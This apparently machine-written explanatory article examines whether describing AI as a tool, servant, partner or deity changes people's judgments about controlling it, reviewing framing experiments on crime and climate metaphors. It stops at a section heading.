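# How servant, tool and deity metaphors affect judgments about controlling advanced AI

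## What metaphors do, and which ones are used for AI

People usually describe artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with something familiar. Companies sell AI "assistants", campaigners ask for controllable "tools", and some technologists and their critics talk of a machine with godlike powers. In these comparisons, users control tools and masters control servants, but nobody controls a god. Researchers in linguistics, law and psychology have asked whether such comparisons only express what people already think about AI or also change what they think.

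A metaphor frame describes one thing in terms of another, which highlights some features and hides others. In the tool frame, AI is an instrument with no aims of its own, and the person who uses it is responsible for the result. In the servant frame, it is an agent that acts under a master's orders, and "slave" is the harshest form of this frame. In the partner frame, it is an equal that works with the user. In the deity frame, it is a god, or at least something with godlike knowledge or power.

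The frame may affect three kinds of judgment. A control judgment is a view on whether people can or should direct, restrict or switch off an AI system. A rights judgment is a view on whether the system should have legal or moral protections. It usually depends on whether the system deserves moral consideration, which means counting a being's interests when deciding how to treat it. A risk judgment is a view on how likely AI is to cause harm or how serious that harm would be.

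### How a metaphor frame works

Lakoff and Johnson (1980) argued in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* that people understand abstract things such as time, ideas and arguments by borrowing the structure of more concrete ones. In "time is money", money is the familiar source and time is the target. Money is a limited resource, and limited resources are valuable, so the metaphor presents time as limited and valuable too. English speakers accordingly talk of spending time, budgeting it and running out of it. A conclusion that a metaphor suggests in this way, even if nobody states it, is called an entailment.

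A metaphor carries over only some features of its source. War has adversaries, positions, attacks, retreats and surrender, and people who treat an argument as a war speak of gaining ground or shooting an opponent down, but not of field hospitals. The choice of source also determines which features of the subject people overlook. Calling an idea someone's brainchild draws attention to its birth and growth, and away from the fact that people buy and sell ideas. Lakoff and Johnson concluded that each metaphor "hides more than it highlights", and that people need several inconsistent metaphors to understand one abstract thing. So the same person can call AI an assistant at one time and a monster at another, and when an experimenter supplies a third metaphor, the other two may also affect that person's judgments.

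In one of their examples, English speakers treat control as a vertical scale when they say that one person has control *over* another, or that someone is *under* control. The servant metaphor places AI at the bottom of that scale, and the deity metaphor places it at the top.

Their evidence consists of everyday English expressions. These are good evidence that people talk in systematic comparisons, but they do not establish that swapping one comparison for another changes anyone's opinion of a policy.

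Take a plain sentence about a hospital ward: "The AI system drafts the weekly rota, and the head nurse approves it." The four frames turn it into these:

- Tool: "The head nurse drafts and approves the weekly rota with the AI system, an instrument like a calculator."
- Servant: "The AI system, a tireless servant, drafts the weekly rota on the orders of the head nurse, who approves it."
- Partner: "The AI system and the head nurse, two colleagues, draft and approve the weekly rota together."
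- Deity: "The AI system, which knows all, hands down the weekly rota, and the head nurse approves it."

The software is the same in each version. If the rota leaves the night shift short of staff, a reader of the tool version will probably blame the nurse or the manufacturer. In the servant version, the reader could also suspect the software of disobedience, which would make no sense for a calculator. In the partner version the nurse and the software share the blame, and in the deity version a reader may wonder whether the nurse's approval meant anything. It is also hard to change the metaphor without changing something else. The partner version gives the software a share in the approval, so a careless experimenter would end up testing the effect of shared approval instead of the metaphor.

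### From Aristotle's slaves to godlike machines

The ideas of tool and servant have long been closely related. In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle divided instruments into the lifeless and the living. A ship's pilot has one of each, the rudder and the look-out man. Aristotle called a slave a living possession and ranked the servant above all other instruments. He treated automation and slavery as substitutes, writing that if a shuttle could weave by itself, master craftsmen would not want servants, "nor masters slaves".

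Aristotle defended slavery at length, but he also recorded that some people thought it contrary to nature and therefore unjust, so his comparison of slaves to tools was tied to a dispute about rights. Elsewhere he reversed the comparison and described a tool as a lifeless slave. He held that a master could be friends with a slave only as a human being, not as a slave, and that friendship with a god fails because the distance is too great. By this reasoning, people could not be partners with a god, or with a slave as a slave.

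The word "robot", from the root *robota* (forced labour), comes from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play that premiered in 1921 (Čapek, 1923, in the English version). In the play, a factory makes artificial workers out of living matter. When a visitor, Helena, says that her town "engaged" some robots, the factory's general manager corrects her, saying that they are "bought and sold". She later objects to the dissection of one, and he replies that "you can't kill machines".

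Helena represents the Humanity League, which wants good treatment for robots. The managers gladly offer to join, since they believe machines should be properly looked after. When she explains that the League wants to liberate the robots, they laugh at the idea of robots voting and earning wages. Both sides had agreed on "good treatment", but the managers meant maintenance and Helena meant freedom. They also disagree about the fits in which robots drop everything and gnash their teeth, which the managers consider a defect and Helena considers a sign of a soul, perhaps of revolt.

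Ten years later a robot named Radius tells her, "I don't want a master", and adds that he wants to be master over people. The robots then kill every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Čapek used the same comparison to depict the robots' obedience, their claim to freedom and their massacre of humans.

Today's usage is milder and more mixed. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 campaign declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, calls for AI to "serve humanity, not the reverse", and for "controllable AI tools" and an off-switch. It uses the servant and tool metaphors within a few lines of each other, both to support human control of AI.

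The deity frame often comes from its critics. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) attacked technology "prophets" who present a godlike superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, as inevitable and themselves as humanity's only protection from it. Merchant (2026) reported in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that artificial intelligence would officially become "Super Intelligence", while rejecting any global scheme to control it. Merchant guesses that "artificial" sounded too much like "fake" to Trump.

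None of these comparisons has become standard. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, participants spoke of "assistants", "proto-entities" and an "invisible friend". Drawing on framing research, the study suggests that unsettled frames leave more room for change. If that is right, a metaphor might change opinions about AI more easily than opinions about an older subject such as crime.

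### Maas's atlas of 55 analogies

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas compiled the fullest inventory of AI analogies, *AI is Like…* (2023), for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. It covers 55 analogies, including "brain", "black box", "weapon", "new electricity" and "stochastic parrot". Maas groups them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has.

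Each analogy has a note on what it emphasises to policymakers. "Tool" emphasises reliability and engineering, and implies no special relation to the AI because the AI is not a subject. "Slave" emphasises full human ownership and direction, and gives the machine no standing. Its entry doesn't mention revolt or emancipation, which is odd because the word "robot" comes from a play in which artificial workers revolt. "Supernatural entity", which includes "god-like AI" and "demon", suggests a force beyond human understanding or control. "Partner" has no entry. The closest is "companion", which raises questions of privacy, deception, human dignity and people's excessive trust.

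Maas argues that analogies influence regulation by affecting what engineers build, which disciplines study the results, which problems reach the agenda, which remedies policymakers consider, and how legislators and courts apply the law. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

Soviet computing illustrates the first point. Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the comparison between man and machine, so Soviet scientists came to see computers as "tools to think with", while the United States later spent $1 billion on a programme for machines that think. But the metaphor was hardly the only influence, since the same ideological campaign also hit genetics and linguistics.

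Calling AI a "product" suggests product-safety law as the policy remedy, but that law can miss dangers that arise while a developer is still building the system.

The legal cases are the most convincing, because judges reason by analogy as part of the job, and the category they choose has consequences even if nobody's feelings about AI change. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the software a "collage tool" that stores compressed copies of their work. Others answered that it is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement, which would point towards fair use. In the United States, a chatbot that resembles a search engine might have some protection from liability for what it produces, while one that counts as a content provider would not.

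That is a different mechanism from a reader seeing the word "servant" and then wanting stricter rules. LawAI offers much less evidence for this second mechanism, chiefly a 2011 experiment that described crime as a beast or a virus. Yet the general claim that metaphorical framing influences policy preferences circulates as though it were settled. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as human, repeats it from earlier work. The claim may well be true, but the size of the effect, particularly for AI, needs to be measured.

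### What each frame would lead people to conclude

The table shows what each of the four frames implies for each judgment. These implications come from the definitions, Maas's notes and stories like Čapek's, so they are hypotheses that experiments may contradict.

| Frame | Control judgment | Rights judgment | Risk judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user can and should direct it, and may switch it off at will | No rights; damage to it is damage to property | Low from the system itself; harm comes from misuse or defects |
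| Servant | It obeys its master, *or* it resists and needs a firmer hand | No rights because someone owns it, *or* freedom because bondage is wrong | Low while it obeys, *or* high because servants revolt |
| Partner | The user and the system share decisions | Some consideration, as for a colleague | Low because the aims agree, *or* higher because users trust it too much |
| Deity | People cannot direct it, and so should defer to it *or* never build it | It needs no protection, *or* it is owed reverence | Low if it is wise and kind, *or* extreme if it is hostile or indifferent |

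Every metaphor in the table except the tool has more than one possible implication. A servant obeys, and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson recommended that role for robots in the title of an essay, "Robots should be slaves". But a servant may also rebel, or deserve freedom. People may trust a god or fear one. A genie, another popular comparison, uses the same magic to grant wishes and cause trouble.

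A theory of how the servant metaphor affects judgments can't be tested if it can explain opposite results. If people who read that AI is a servant support an off-switch more than other readers do, a researcher can say this is because servants ought to obey, or because servants revolt. If they support it less, the researcher can say this is because servants are obedient and nobody needs the switch, or because servants deserve their freedom.

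A useful study therefore specifies in advance which judgment a metaphor will change, in which direction, and compared with which other metaphor. The comparison matters because "servant" may raise worry relative to "tool" but lower it relative to "god". The study also has to measure separately whether people think advanced AI *can* be controlled and whether they think it *should* be, because someone who believes that nobody could control a superintelligence may want a ban on building one for that reason.

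### Counts, correlations and experiments

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". About 10% named some kind of tool and 1% a god. These figures measure how common each metaphor is, but they can't show whether it affects people's judgments. Counts taken from news or essays have a further weakness, because a critic who mocks talk of godlike AI adds as much to the total as a believer does.

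Cheng and colleagues found that people who compared AI to a god tended to trust it more, and people who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. These are correlations, which means that two things tend to go together. Researchers often express a correlation as *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. The correlation between god comparisons and trust doesn't show that the word "god" produces trust. People who are already enthusiastic about AI may choose grand comparisons, or a third factor, such as a good experience with a chatbot, may cause both the comparison and the trust.

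A randomised experiment deals with this by letting chance decide who reads which wording. With enough readers, the groups will be similar in age, politics and prior trust, so a difference in their answers probably comes from the text. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, compared the views of 815 people before and after they read about AI. Some passages used anthropomorphic language, which gives a machine human traits such as thinking, wanting or deciding. That wording made no substantial difference to people's views. A separate text about the dangers of AI did shift opinion, so the measures were able to detect a change.

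Participants in metaphor experiments typically read one short passage and answer immediately. Outside the laboratory, people hear the same comparison for years, often from someone they trust or distrust, so a null result doesn't rule out an effect from long exposure.

### How to read the numbers

Suppose 200 people read about the hospital rota, half of them in the tool version and half in the servant version. They then rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that the system needs an off-switch. The tool readers average 5.0 and the servant readers 5.3. Within each group the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is roughly how far a typical reader falls from the average. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by that spread:

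d = (5.3 − 5.0) / 1.5 = 0.2

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the two groups' ratings overlap almost entirely. If the ratings follow a bell curve and someone picks one reader at random from each group, the reader from the servant group will give the higher rating about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

Chance alone could also produce such a gap. If the wording had no effect, about 16 in 100 experiments of this size would still show a difference of 0.3 or more in either direction. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5 in 100. With 300 readers in each group, the figure for the same gap would be between 1 and 2 in 100, so the result would count as significant.

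A result that fails this test is ambiguous, because the wording may have no effect or the study may have had too few readers to detect one. A Bayes factor can help distinguish these cases by measuring how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For example, one hypothesis could be that the servant wording adds exactly 0.3 points, and the other that it has no effect. With 100 readers per group and an observed gap of 0.3, the data fit the first hypothesis about 2.7 times better, which is weak support. With 300 per group and the same gap, the factor is about 20. If the groups of 300 showed no gap, the factor would be about 20 in favour of no effect, which is positive evidence that the wording did not add 0.3 points. A factor near 1 favours neither hypothesis. In real studies, researchers seldom test one exact value and instead spread the hypothesis over a range of possible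 effects. They should choose that range before they see the data, because the factor depends on it.

Preregistration means that researchers publicly record their prediction, sample size and analysis before they collect any data. Without it, a researcher studying the four frames could look through 18 comparisons, because the frames form six pairs and each pair is compared on three judgments. If no metaphor had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 60% chance that at least one came out significant. A researcher who reported only that one and explained it afterward could mislead readers without meaning to.

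Replication means running a study again with new participants, preferably by another team. Repeating the exact wording checks whether the first result was luck, while changing it checks whether the finding applies to servants in general or only to one sentence about a rota. Replication matters most for small first studies. With 100 readers per group, a gap must reach about 0.42 points to be significant, so if the true gap is 0.3, every study of that size that finds the effect overstates it by more than a third.

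## Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reports the crime experiment that LawAI cites as evidence. English speakers describe crime both as an animal that preys on victims and as a disease that plagues a city. The two psychologists, then at Stanford University, first asked 28 people how they would deal with a real wild beast or a real virus in a city. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to trace its source and keep it from spreading, for example by teaching residents better hygiene. The researchers therefore predicted that readers would favour police and prisons if a text called crime a beast, and social reform if it called crime a virus.

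### The first Addison experiment

In the main experiment, 485 students at Stanford and the University of California, Merced, read a short report about crime in a fictional city, Addison. In one version crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and in the other it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest of the text was identical, including the statistics, which showed reported crimes rising from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007 and murders rising from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote what they thought Addison should do.

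Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement and reform. Enforcement meant police, prisons or harsher penalties, while reform meant looking for root causes or improving the economy, schools or health care. The coders put a mixed answer in the category with more of its suggestions, and counted an evenly mixed one as half in each. Thirty students made no suggestion, which left 455 answers.

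Most readers in both groups wanted enforcement, which made up 74% of the answers from "beast" readers and 56% from "virus" readers. The gap is about 17 percentage points before rounding, and the effect size, *d*, is about 0.36, between small and medium. If 100 readers could read each version without remembering the other, about 56 would ask for enforcement both times, 26 would ask for reform both times, and 17 would ask for enforcement after "beast" but reform after "virus". This assumes that nobody would change in the opposite direction.

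The students also underlined the part of the report that they said had influenced them most. Only 15 of the 485 chose the metaphor, and most chose the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone. Excluding those 15 did not change the result. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor influenced the students without their noticing, though some may have underlined the statistics because numbers seemed a more respectable reason.

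### One word, first or last

The students' two versions differed in several vivid verbs as well as the nouns. Thibodeau and Boroditsky changed only one word in the next experiment, which they ran on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One version said "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", and the other replaced "beast" with "virus". They rewrote the rest of the report with phrases that suit either metaphor, such as saying that Addison had once been "in good shape" but its "defense systems" had weakened.

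Among 253 readers, 71% of the "beast" group and 54% of the "virus" group suggested enforcement. Many readers asked only for more police, which could mean more arrests or more prevention. The researchers had also asked what a police officer's role in Addison was. When they used those replies to reclassify the ambiguous answers, the figures fell to 59% and 37%.

To test whether the word "beast" makes people think of cages wherever they see it, the researchers asked 236 people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" and then showed them the report without either word. The two groups suggested enforcement about equally often (64% and 65%), so the word apparently had to describe crime to have an effect.

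The metaphor's position also mattered. When 178 readers chose one of four areas for further investigation, 40% of the "beast" group picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the "virus" group. When the researchers moved the metaphor from the first sentence to the last, the difference disappeared (31% and 36%). They argued that an early metaphor affects how people understand everything after it, so that "defense systems" suggests walls to "beast" readers and antibodies to "virus" readers, while a metaphor in the last sentence comes too late to have this effect. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on two experiments with about 350 readers in total.

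Thibodeau and Boroditsky's boldest claim, that the metaphors divided readers more than party did, relies on an unfair comparison. Across the four online experiments, 48% of Republicans' answers favoured enforcement, compared with 40% for Democrats and Independents together. That 8-point gap is much smaller than the 18 to 22 points they attribute to the metaphor. But the party gap comes from all four experiments, and the metaphor gap only from the two in which the metaphor had an effect.

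### A fixed list of policies

People who write their own suggestion may put down whatever comes to mind first, but in the real world they usually compare other people's proposals. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore gave readers a list of options: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, school reform with after-school programmes, and economic welfare with new jobs. Two of the three experiments added neighbourhood watch schemes with more community outreach.

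To classify these policies, the researchers asked 35 other people to rate each one from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). Patrols and prison sentences averaged over 85, while schools and welfare averaged about 20. The neighbourhood watch scored 59, so the researchers counted it as enforcement.

Across the three experiments (939 readers), 42% of those who read "beast" ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 31% of those who read "virus", a gap of 11 points (*d* ≈ 0.23). The gap remained when the researchers excluded everyone who had chosen the neighbourhood watch. This time party mattered about twice as much as the metaphor, with 55% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats choosing enforcement. Republicans also seemed less affected by the metaphor than other readers, perhaps because they already had firm views on crime.

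The 2013 experiments also provide better evidence that the metaphor influences readers without their noticing. Two of them asked readers to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". Just under half of the readers remembered the metaphor or something close to it. Those who had forgotten it were as likely as the others to choose a policy that matched it.

Overall support for enforcement was 19% in one experiment, 76% in the next and 39% in the last, and these larger differences have no good explanation. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point to the added policy and to more conservative readers in the later experiments. Neither explains the drop from 76% to 39%, because those two experiments offered the same five policies to people from the same website. The metaphor gap was reassuringly similar in all three experiments (10, 13 and 11 points), but the unexplained drop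 was about three times as large.

### A version without a metaphor

None of these experiments could show whether "beast" had pushed readers towards enforcement or "virus" had pushed them away from it. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a third version of the report, which began "Crime is a problem". They suspected that phrases such as "defense systems have weakened" also influenced readers, so they gave half of their readers a report that replaced those phrases with plain wording. In two of the four experiments, they asked for people's policy preferences both before and after the report.

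The first experiment was in Dutch and used a real city, Almere, because the Netherlands is small enough that Dutch readers would know it has no Addison. The other three used Addison and American readers. The first three experiments had about 250 people each, enough to detect a medium effect but not a small one, so the fourth had 1,026. Everyone ranked the five policies from 2013 and got a score from 0 to 2 for how many of their top two were enforcement policies.

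The metaphor had no significant effect in any of the four experiments. In the largest, the average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Removing the supporting phrases made no difference either.

Reading about crime did change opinion, whichever version people read. The average score rose from 1.16 before the report to 1.44 after it in the Dutch experiment, and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. Part of this rise may come from the questions, since the one before the report was about the country's top ten cities and the one after it was about a single city with a crime wave. The list of policies was also unbalanced. Three of the five counted as enforcement, so ranking them at random would give an average score of 1.2, and a score of 1 does not mean that someone was neutral. Steen and colleagues acknowledged that a balanced list would have been better.

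### How the neighbourhood watch changed the result

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied with two new experiments and new ratings of the policies. They objected to how Steen and colleagues had coded the answers, arguing that people probably think hardest about their first choice and that a score with only three possible values should not be analysed as if it were continuous. They also thought that even the fourth experiment might have been too small.

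These objections don't explain the disagreement. Steen and colleagues had also analysed first choices alone, with the kind of statistical model that Thibodeau and Boroditsky prefer, and still found no effect of the metaphor. Their largest experiment had 178 "beast" readers and 172 "virus" readers of the original report, within the 150 to 200 per group that Thibodeau and Boroditsky calculated for their new study.

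The neighbourhood watch matters far more. Its rating fell from 59 out of 100 in 2011 to 37 in 2014, on the reform side, while ratings of the other four policies hardly changed. The 242 people who rated it in 2014 also matched it with the virus more often than with the beast. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that the end of the economic crisis and news about race and policing changed how Americans saw such schemes. They may be right, but the 2011 rating came from only 35 people, who disagreed widely, so the scheme may never have belonged clearly with enforcement.

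They then combined data from 526 new readers with data from the 350 readers in Steen and colleagues' largest experiment who had seen the original report with a metaphor in it. The table shows how many of these 876 people favoured enforcement, depending on how the neighbourhood watch is counted. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

| Treatment of the neighbourhood watch | Enforcement share, "beast" | Enforcement share, "virus" |
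|---|---|---|
| Counts as enforcement, as in 2013 | 54% | 61% |
| Counts as reform, as in the 2014 ratings | 34% | 30% |
| Excluded, along with everyone who chose it | 43% | 43% |

The old classification makes "virus" readers look tougher on crime, which is the opposite of the prediction. The new one makes "beast" readers look tougher, and the groups are the same if neighbourhood watch is left out. Neighbourhood watch was the only policy whose popularity clearly depended on the metaphor, with 32% of "virus" readers and 20% of "beast" readers choosing it. If anything, "beast" readers liked the jobs and welfare policy more than "virus" readers did (24% against 18%), although it should have appealed to "virus" readers.

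Thibodeau and Boroditsky regard the new classification as correct, and their ratings support it. They also regard the result as a replication, but the gap of about 4 points is significant only in a statistical model that takes account of readers' sex, age and politics. In that model, the estimated effect for men is practically zero. In a simple comparison of the two percentages, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 16 times in 100.

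Their other new experiment avoided the problem by offering only two policies, street patrols and school reform. Of 521 readers, 61% of the "beast" group chose patrols, compared with 53% of the "virus" group. The researchers found that 54% of all choices matched the metaphor, significantly more than half. Comparing the two groups directly gives weaker evidence, because a gap this large would occur by chance about 8 times in 100 if the metaphor had no effect. The effect size (*d*) is about 0.15, less than half that in the first experiment. Party again made a much bigger difference, with 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats choosing patrols.

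So there probably is an effect of the metaphor on policy choices, but it is much smaller than the 2011 figures suggested.

### The missing neutral condition

The two sides also disagree about what to compare a metaphor with. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argue that randomly assigning readers to "beast" or "virus" is enough to show that the two words lead to different answers, and that adding a group who read "problem" does not show which metaphor causes the difference. If "beast" and "problem" readers gave the same answers, "beast" might have no effect, or "problem" might have the same effect as "beast".

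They supported this with ratings from 248 people. "Problem" scored 58 out of 100 for how severe it made crime seem, compared with 78 for "virus" and 80 for "beast". "Problem" was also a far more common way to talk about crime. "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors on severity, at 81, but it also sounded much more conventional than they did. So a researcher who replaces "beast" with "problem" removes the metaphor but also makes crime sound milder and the sentence more ordinary.

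They were just as critical of asking people for their views beforehand. Some people will stick to their first answer to stay consistent, while others will guess that the experimenter wants them to change it.

These are good reasons not to call any wording neutral, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky had used such a baseline in 2011. Readers in the synonym experiment saw "Crime is ravaging the city of Addison" and divided about equally between enforcement and reform once the "more police" answers had been re-sorted. The researchers took this as a sign that both metaphors had influenced people. In 2015 they rejected the same sentence as a baseline, arguing that removing a word produces a different text, not a neutral one.

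Comparing a metaphor with an ordinary word can also be useful even if the ordinary word isn't neutral. A newspaper editor who is thinking of calling crime a beast wants to know what readers would conclude from the ordinary word, with its usual associations. The experiments by Steen and colleagues show that the choice of word hardly affects what readers conclude about these policies. But the experiments can't separate the effect of the metaphor from the effect of making crime sound more severe.

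### Later replications

Christmann and Göhring (2016), an independent team, returned to the original open question in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. They gave students and graduates in Germany a translation of the first Addison report and analysed 115 answers. Half of the participants read that crime *is* a beast or a virus, and half that it is *like* one, which made no difference.

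The researchers left out the answers that contained as much enforcement as reform, which were about a quarter of the total. Among the rest, 43% of "beast" readers and 24% of "virus" readers favoured enforcement. This difference was significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value, but it would have fallen just short on the more usual two-tailed test. When the researchers split the mixed answers between the two categories, as the 2011 coders had done, the figures became 45% and 32%, and the difference was no longer significant even on the one-tailed test.

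Christmann and Göhring nevertheless called the replication successful, and others have repeated that verdict. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists the German study as the only replication of the 2011 paper, *Metaphors We Think With*, and marks it as a success based on its abstract. The catalogue lists no preregistered replication of the Addison experiments, and none of the papers in the dispute reports a preregistered analysis. This is a serious gap because the results depend so much on coding decisions.

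*Extended Metaphors are the Home Runs of Persuasion* (Thibodeau, 2016) found that a crime metaphor had a stronger effect when the policies continued it, with reforms described as "treatments" for the virus and harsh policing as "attacking" the beast. Matching words alone did not explain the result, because "treating" the virus with more police had no special appeal. Politicians often extend metaphors in this way, so experiments that use a single metaphorical word may understate the effect of a whole speech.

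In *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages*, participants read messages that called loan fraud an "enemy", a "virus" or an "issue". The wording did not affect their support for action against it, but participants with no experience of such fraud considered it more severe when they read "enemy" than when they read "issue". A metaphor may therefore change how severe people think a risk is without changing their support for action against it.

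### Consequences for any test of a metaphor

Researchers need to classify the possible answers before they see the results, using ratings from people similar to the participants and from the same period. This will be difficult with AI. Suppose an experimenter calls an AI system either a servant or a tool, then offers readers a list of policies that includes letting the system refuse dangerous orders. Some readers will see that policy as a safeguard for humans and others as a right for the machine. If the experimenter decides which it is after seeing the answers, the same data could support opposite conclusions, as with the neighbourhood watch. Publishing the raw choices at least lets others check the analysis. Thibodeau and Boroditsky could reanalyse the data from Steen and colleagues only because that team had published its raw choices.

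To show that "servant" or "god" changes judgments compared with plain language, a study also needs a version that uses a plain term such as "the AI system". It also needs ratings of how severe, familiar and vivid each wording seems. If the plain version also sounds less threatening, the researcher can't attribute the whole difference in judgments to the metaphor.

Recruiting enough readers may be the most expensive lesson to apply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 17 points, as in the first Addison experiment, a study needs about 120 readers in each group. To detect a gap of 5 points, which is closer to the 2015 estimates, it needs nearly 1,400 in each group.

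## Climate change as a war or a race, and the average size of metaphor effects

In the crime experiments, each metaphor suggested a different remedy. "War" and "race" both suggest acting quickly against climate change, so an experiment that compares them tests whether a metaphor can change how urgent a problem seems even when the suggested remedy is much the same.

Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, gave people a short article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions. Depending on the version, it described a war against climate change, a race against it, or the issue of climate change. The researchers also varied the deadline. Some versions described a plan to cut emissions by more than 25% by 2025 and the harm that experts expected without cuts in the next 10 years. Other versions changed the date to 2115 and the period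 to 100 years.

*The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) reprinted two of the passages. The war version included the question of when Americans would start to "combat" excessive energy use, a call for the entire country to be "recruited to fight this deadly battle", and the closing line "This is a war we can't afford to lose!" In the plain version, Americans would "address" their energy use, and climate change was a situation they couldn't afford to ignore. In the race version, according to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, they would "go after" their energy use.

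Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to change their behaviour to save energy. They also agreed more with the evidence that global warming is real and caused by humans. These differences remained when the deadline was longer. People who read the plain version mostly fell between the other two groups, so "war" may have raised the sense of urgency and "race" may have lowered it. A campaigner who replaces "issue" with "war" should therefore expect a smaller effect than one who replaces "race" with "war".

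About 3,000 Americans took part online, in three samples balanced between Democrats and Republicans. Gaele and colleagues point out that this balance doesn't show that the metaphor worked on both parties, because an effect among Democrats alone could have produced the average difference.

The war and plain versions also differed in more than the metaphor. The war version referred to the "destruction" of natural resources, which is a literal claim, where the plain version referred to their "use". It also used "deadly" in place of "important". These words may have made the war version more alarming to some readers, much as "beast" made crime sound more severe than "problem" did.

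### Two later tests

In a master's thesis at the University of Zagreb, *Utjecaj metafore rata i vremenskog roka na percepciju klimatskih promjena*, Hinić (2023) adapted the articles for Croatia. The 310 participants, recruited mainly through Facebook groups and acquaintances, read about climate change as either a "war" or a "problem", with a deadline of 10 or 100 years. On scales from 1 to 5, both groups rated urgency at about 4.2 and willingness to change their behaviour at about 3.5. Worry averaged 4.1 for "war" and 4.0 for "problem". The differences between the two framings were not significant, and neither was the effect of the deadline.

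This failure to replicate is only weak evidence against the 2017 result. Hinić left out the race version, so the experiment could not test the comparison that produced the clearest difference in 2017. Participants already believed in climate change almost unanimously (4.8 out of 5), which left little room for the war metaphor to persuade anyone, and only 21 identified as politically right-wing. Hinić also describes the 2017 effect as small and notes that the American study had more participants, which made the effect easier to detect.

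Gaele and colleagues compared 63 Democrats with 63 Republicans. They measured participants' fear, anger and support for climate action before and after each person read either an article that described climate change as a war or a plain one. After the war article, support rose significantly only among Democrats, and fear rose significantly only among Republicans. Anger fell whichever article people read.

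The title of their paper presents this as a difference between the parties, but a significant result for one party and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the parties differ. Only 31 or 32 people from each party read each article. Across both parties, support rose by 0.8 points after the war article and fell by 0.2 after the plain one, on a scale from 7 to 42. The gap of about 1 point is less than a tenth of the standard deviation. People who read the war article did not report significantly more fear than those who read the plain one (13.6 against 12.8, on a scale from 8 to 48).

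The researchers had also rewritten the articles to make the contrast stronger. They added exclamation marks and the sentence "We must keep the enemy away from us!" to the war version, and removed the target year from the plain version but not the war version. Any difference could therefore come from the punctuation or the deadline.

In an experiment reported by the University of Oslo, O'Dowd showed 500 people environmental campaigns about either war or life in the sea. Those who saw the war campaigns used more war language when they wrote about climate change. This is evidence that people repeat a metaphor they have just seen, but they can do so without changing their minds.

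### Why a war seems more urgent, and what that may cost

Defeat is more serious in a war than in a race, because the losers may lose their homes, their country or their lives. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau suggest, in The Conversation's summary, that war metaphors make people want to avoid defeat by reminding them of death, destruction and struggle. Matlock, Thibodeau and Flusberg (2018), in *War metaphors in public discourse*, similarly argue that these metaphors have an urgent, negative tone that attracts attention and prompts action.

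If this explanation is right, people should feel worse after reading a war metaphor. There is little evidence that they do. Hinić asked readers how upset they had felt, and the "war" group averaged 2.8 out of 5 and the others 2.6, a difference that was not significant. The fear scores from Gaele's team are no clearer.

A threatening metaphor can also make people feel helpless. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on wording, describes an experiment by Hauser and Schwarz (2020). Participants read about Joe, a man newly diagnosed with cancer, in a story that described his life with the disease as either a "battle" or a "journey". They then rated how much they agreed with statements that treated cancer as fate, such as that nothing people do can save them from a cancer they are destined to have. Those who read the battle story agreed more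 with these statements.

If the aim is to prevent cancer, this effect is counterproductive, because someone who thinks cancer is a matter of fate has less reason to stop smoking. But the study compared two metaphors with each other, so the difference may come from "journey" reducing fatalism rather than "battle" increasing it. The study also measured beliefs, not behavior such as skipping screening appointments.

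Climate campaigners could face the same problem if a stronger enemy makes the fight look hopeless. Hinić adds that nobody can say when a war on climate change would be over, and that the public lost interest in the wars on drugs and poverty partly for that reason. A metaphor for AI could likewise raise people's estimate of the danger while lowering their confidence that anyone can control it. Researchers who measured only worry would count that metaphor as a success.

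### Three meta-analyses

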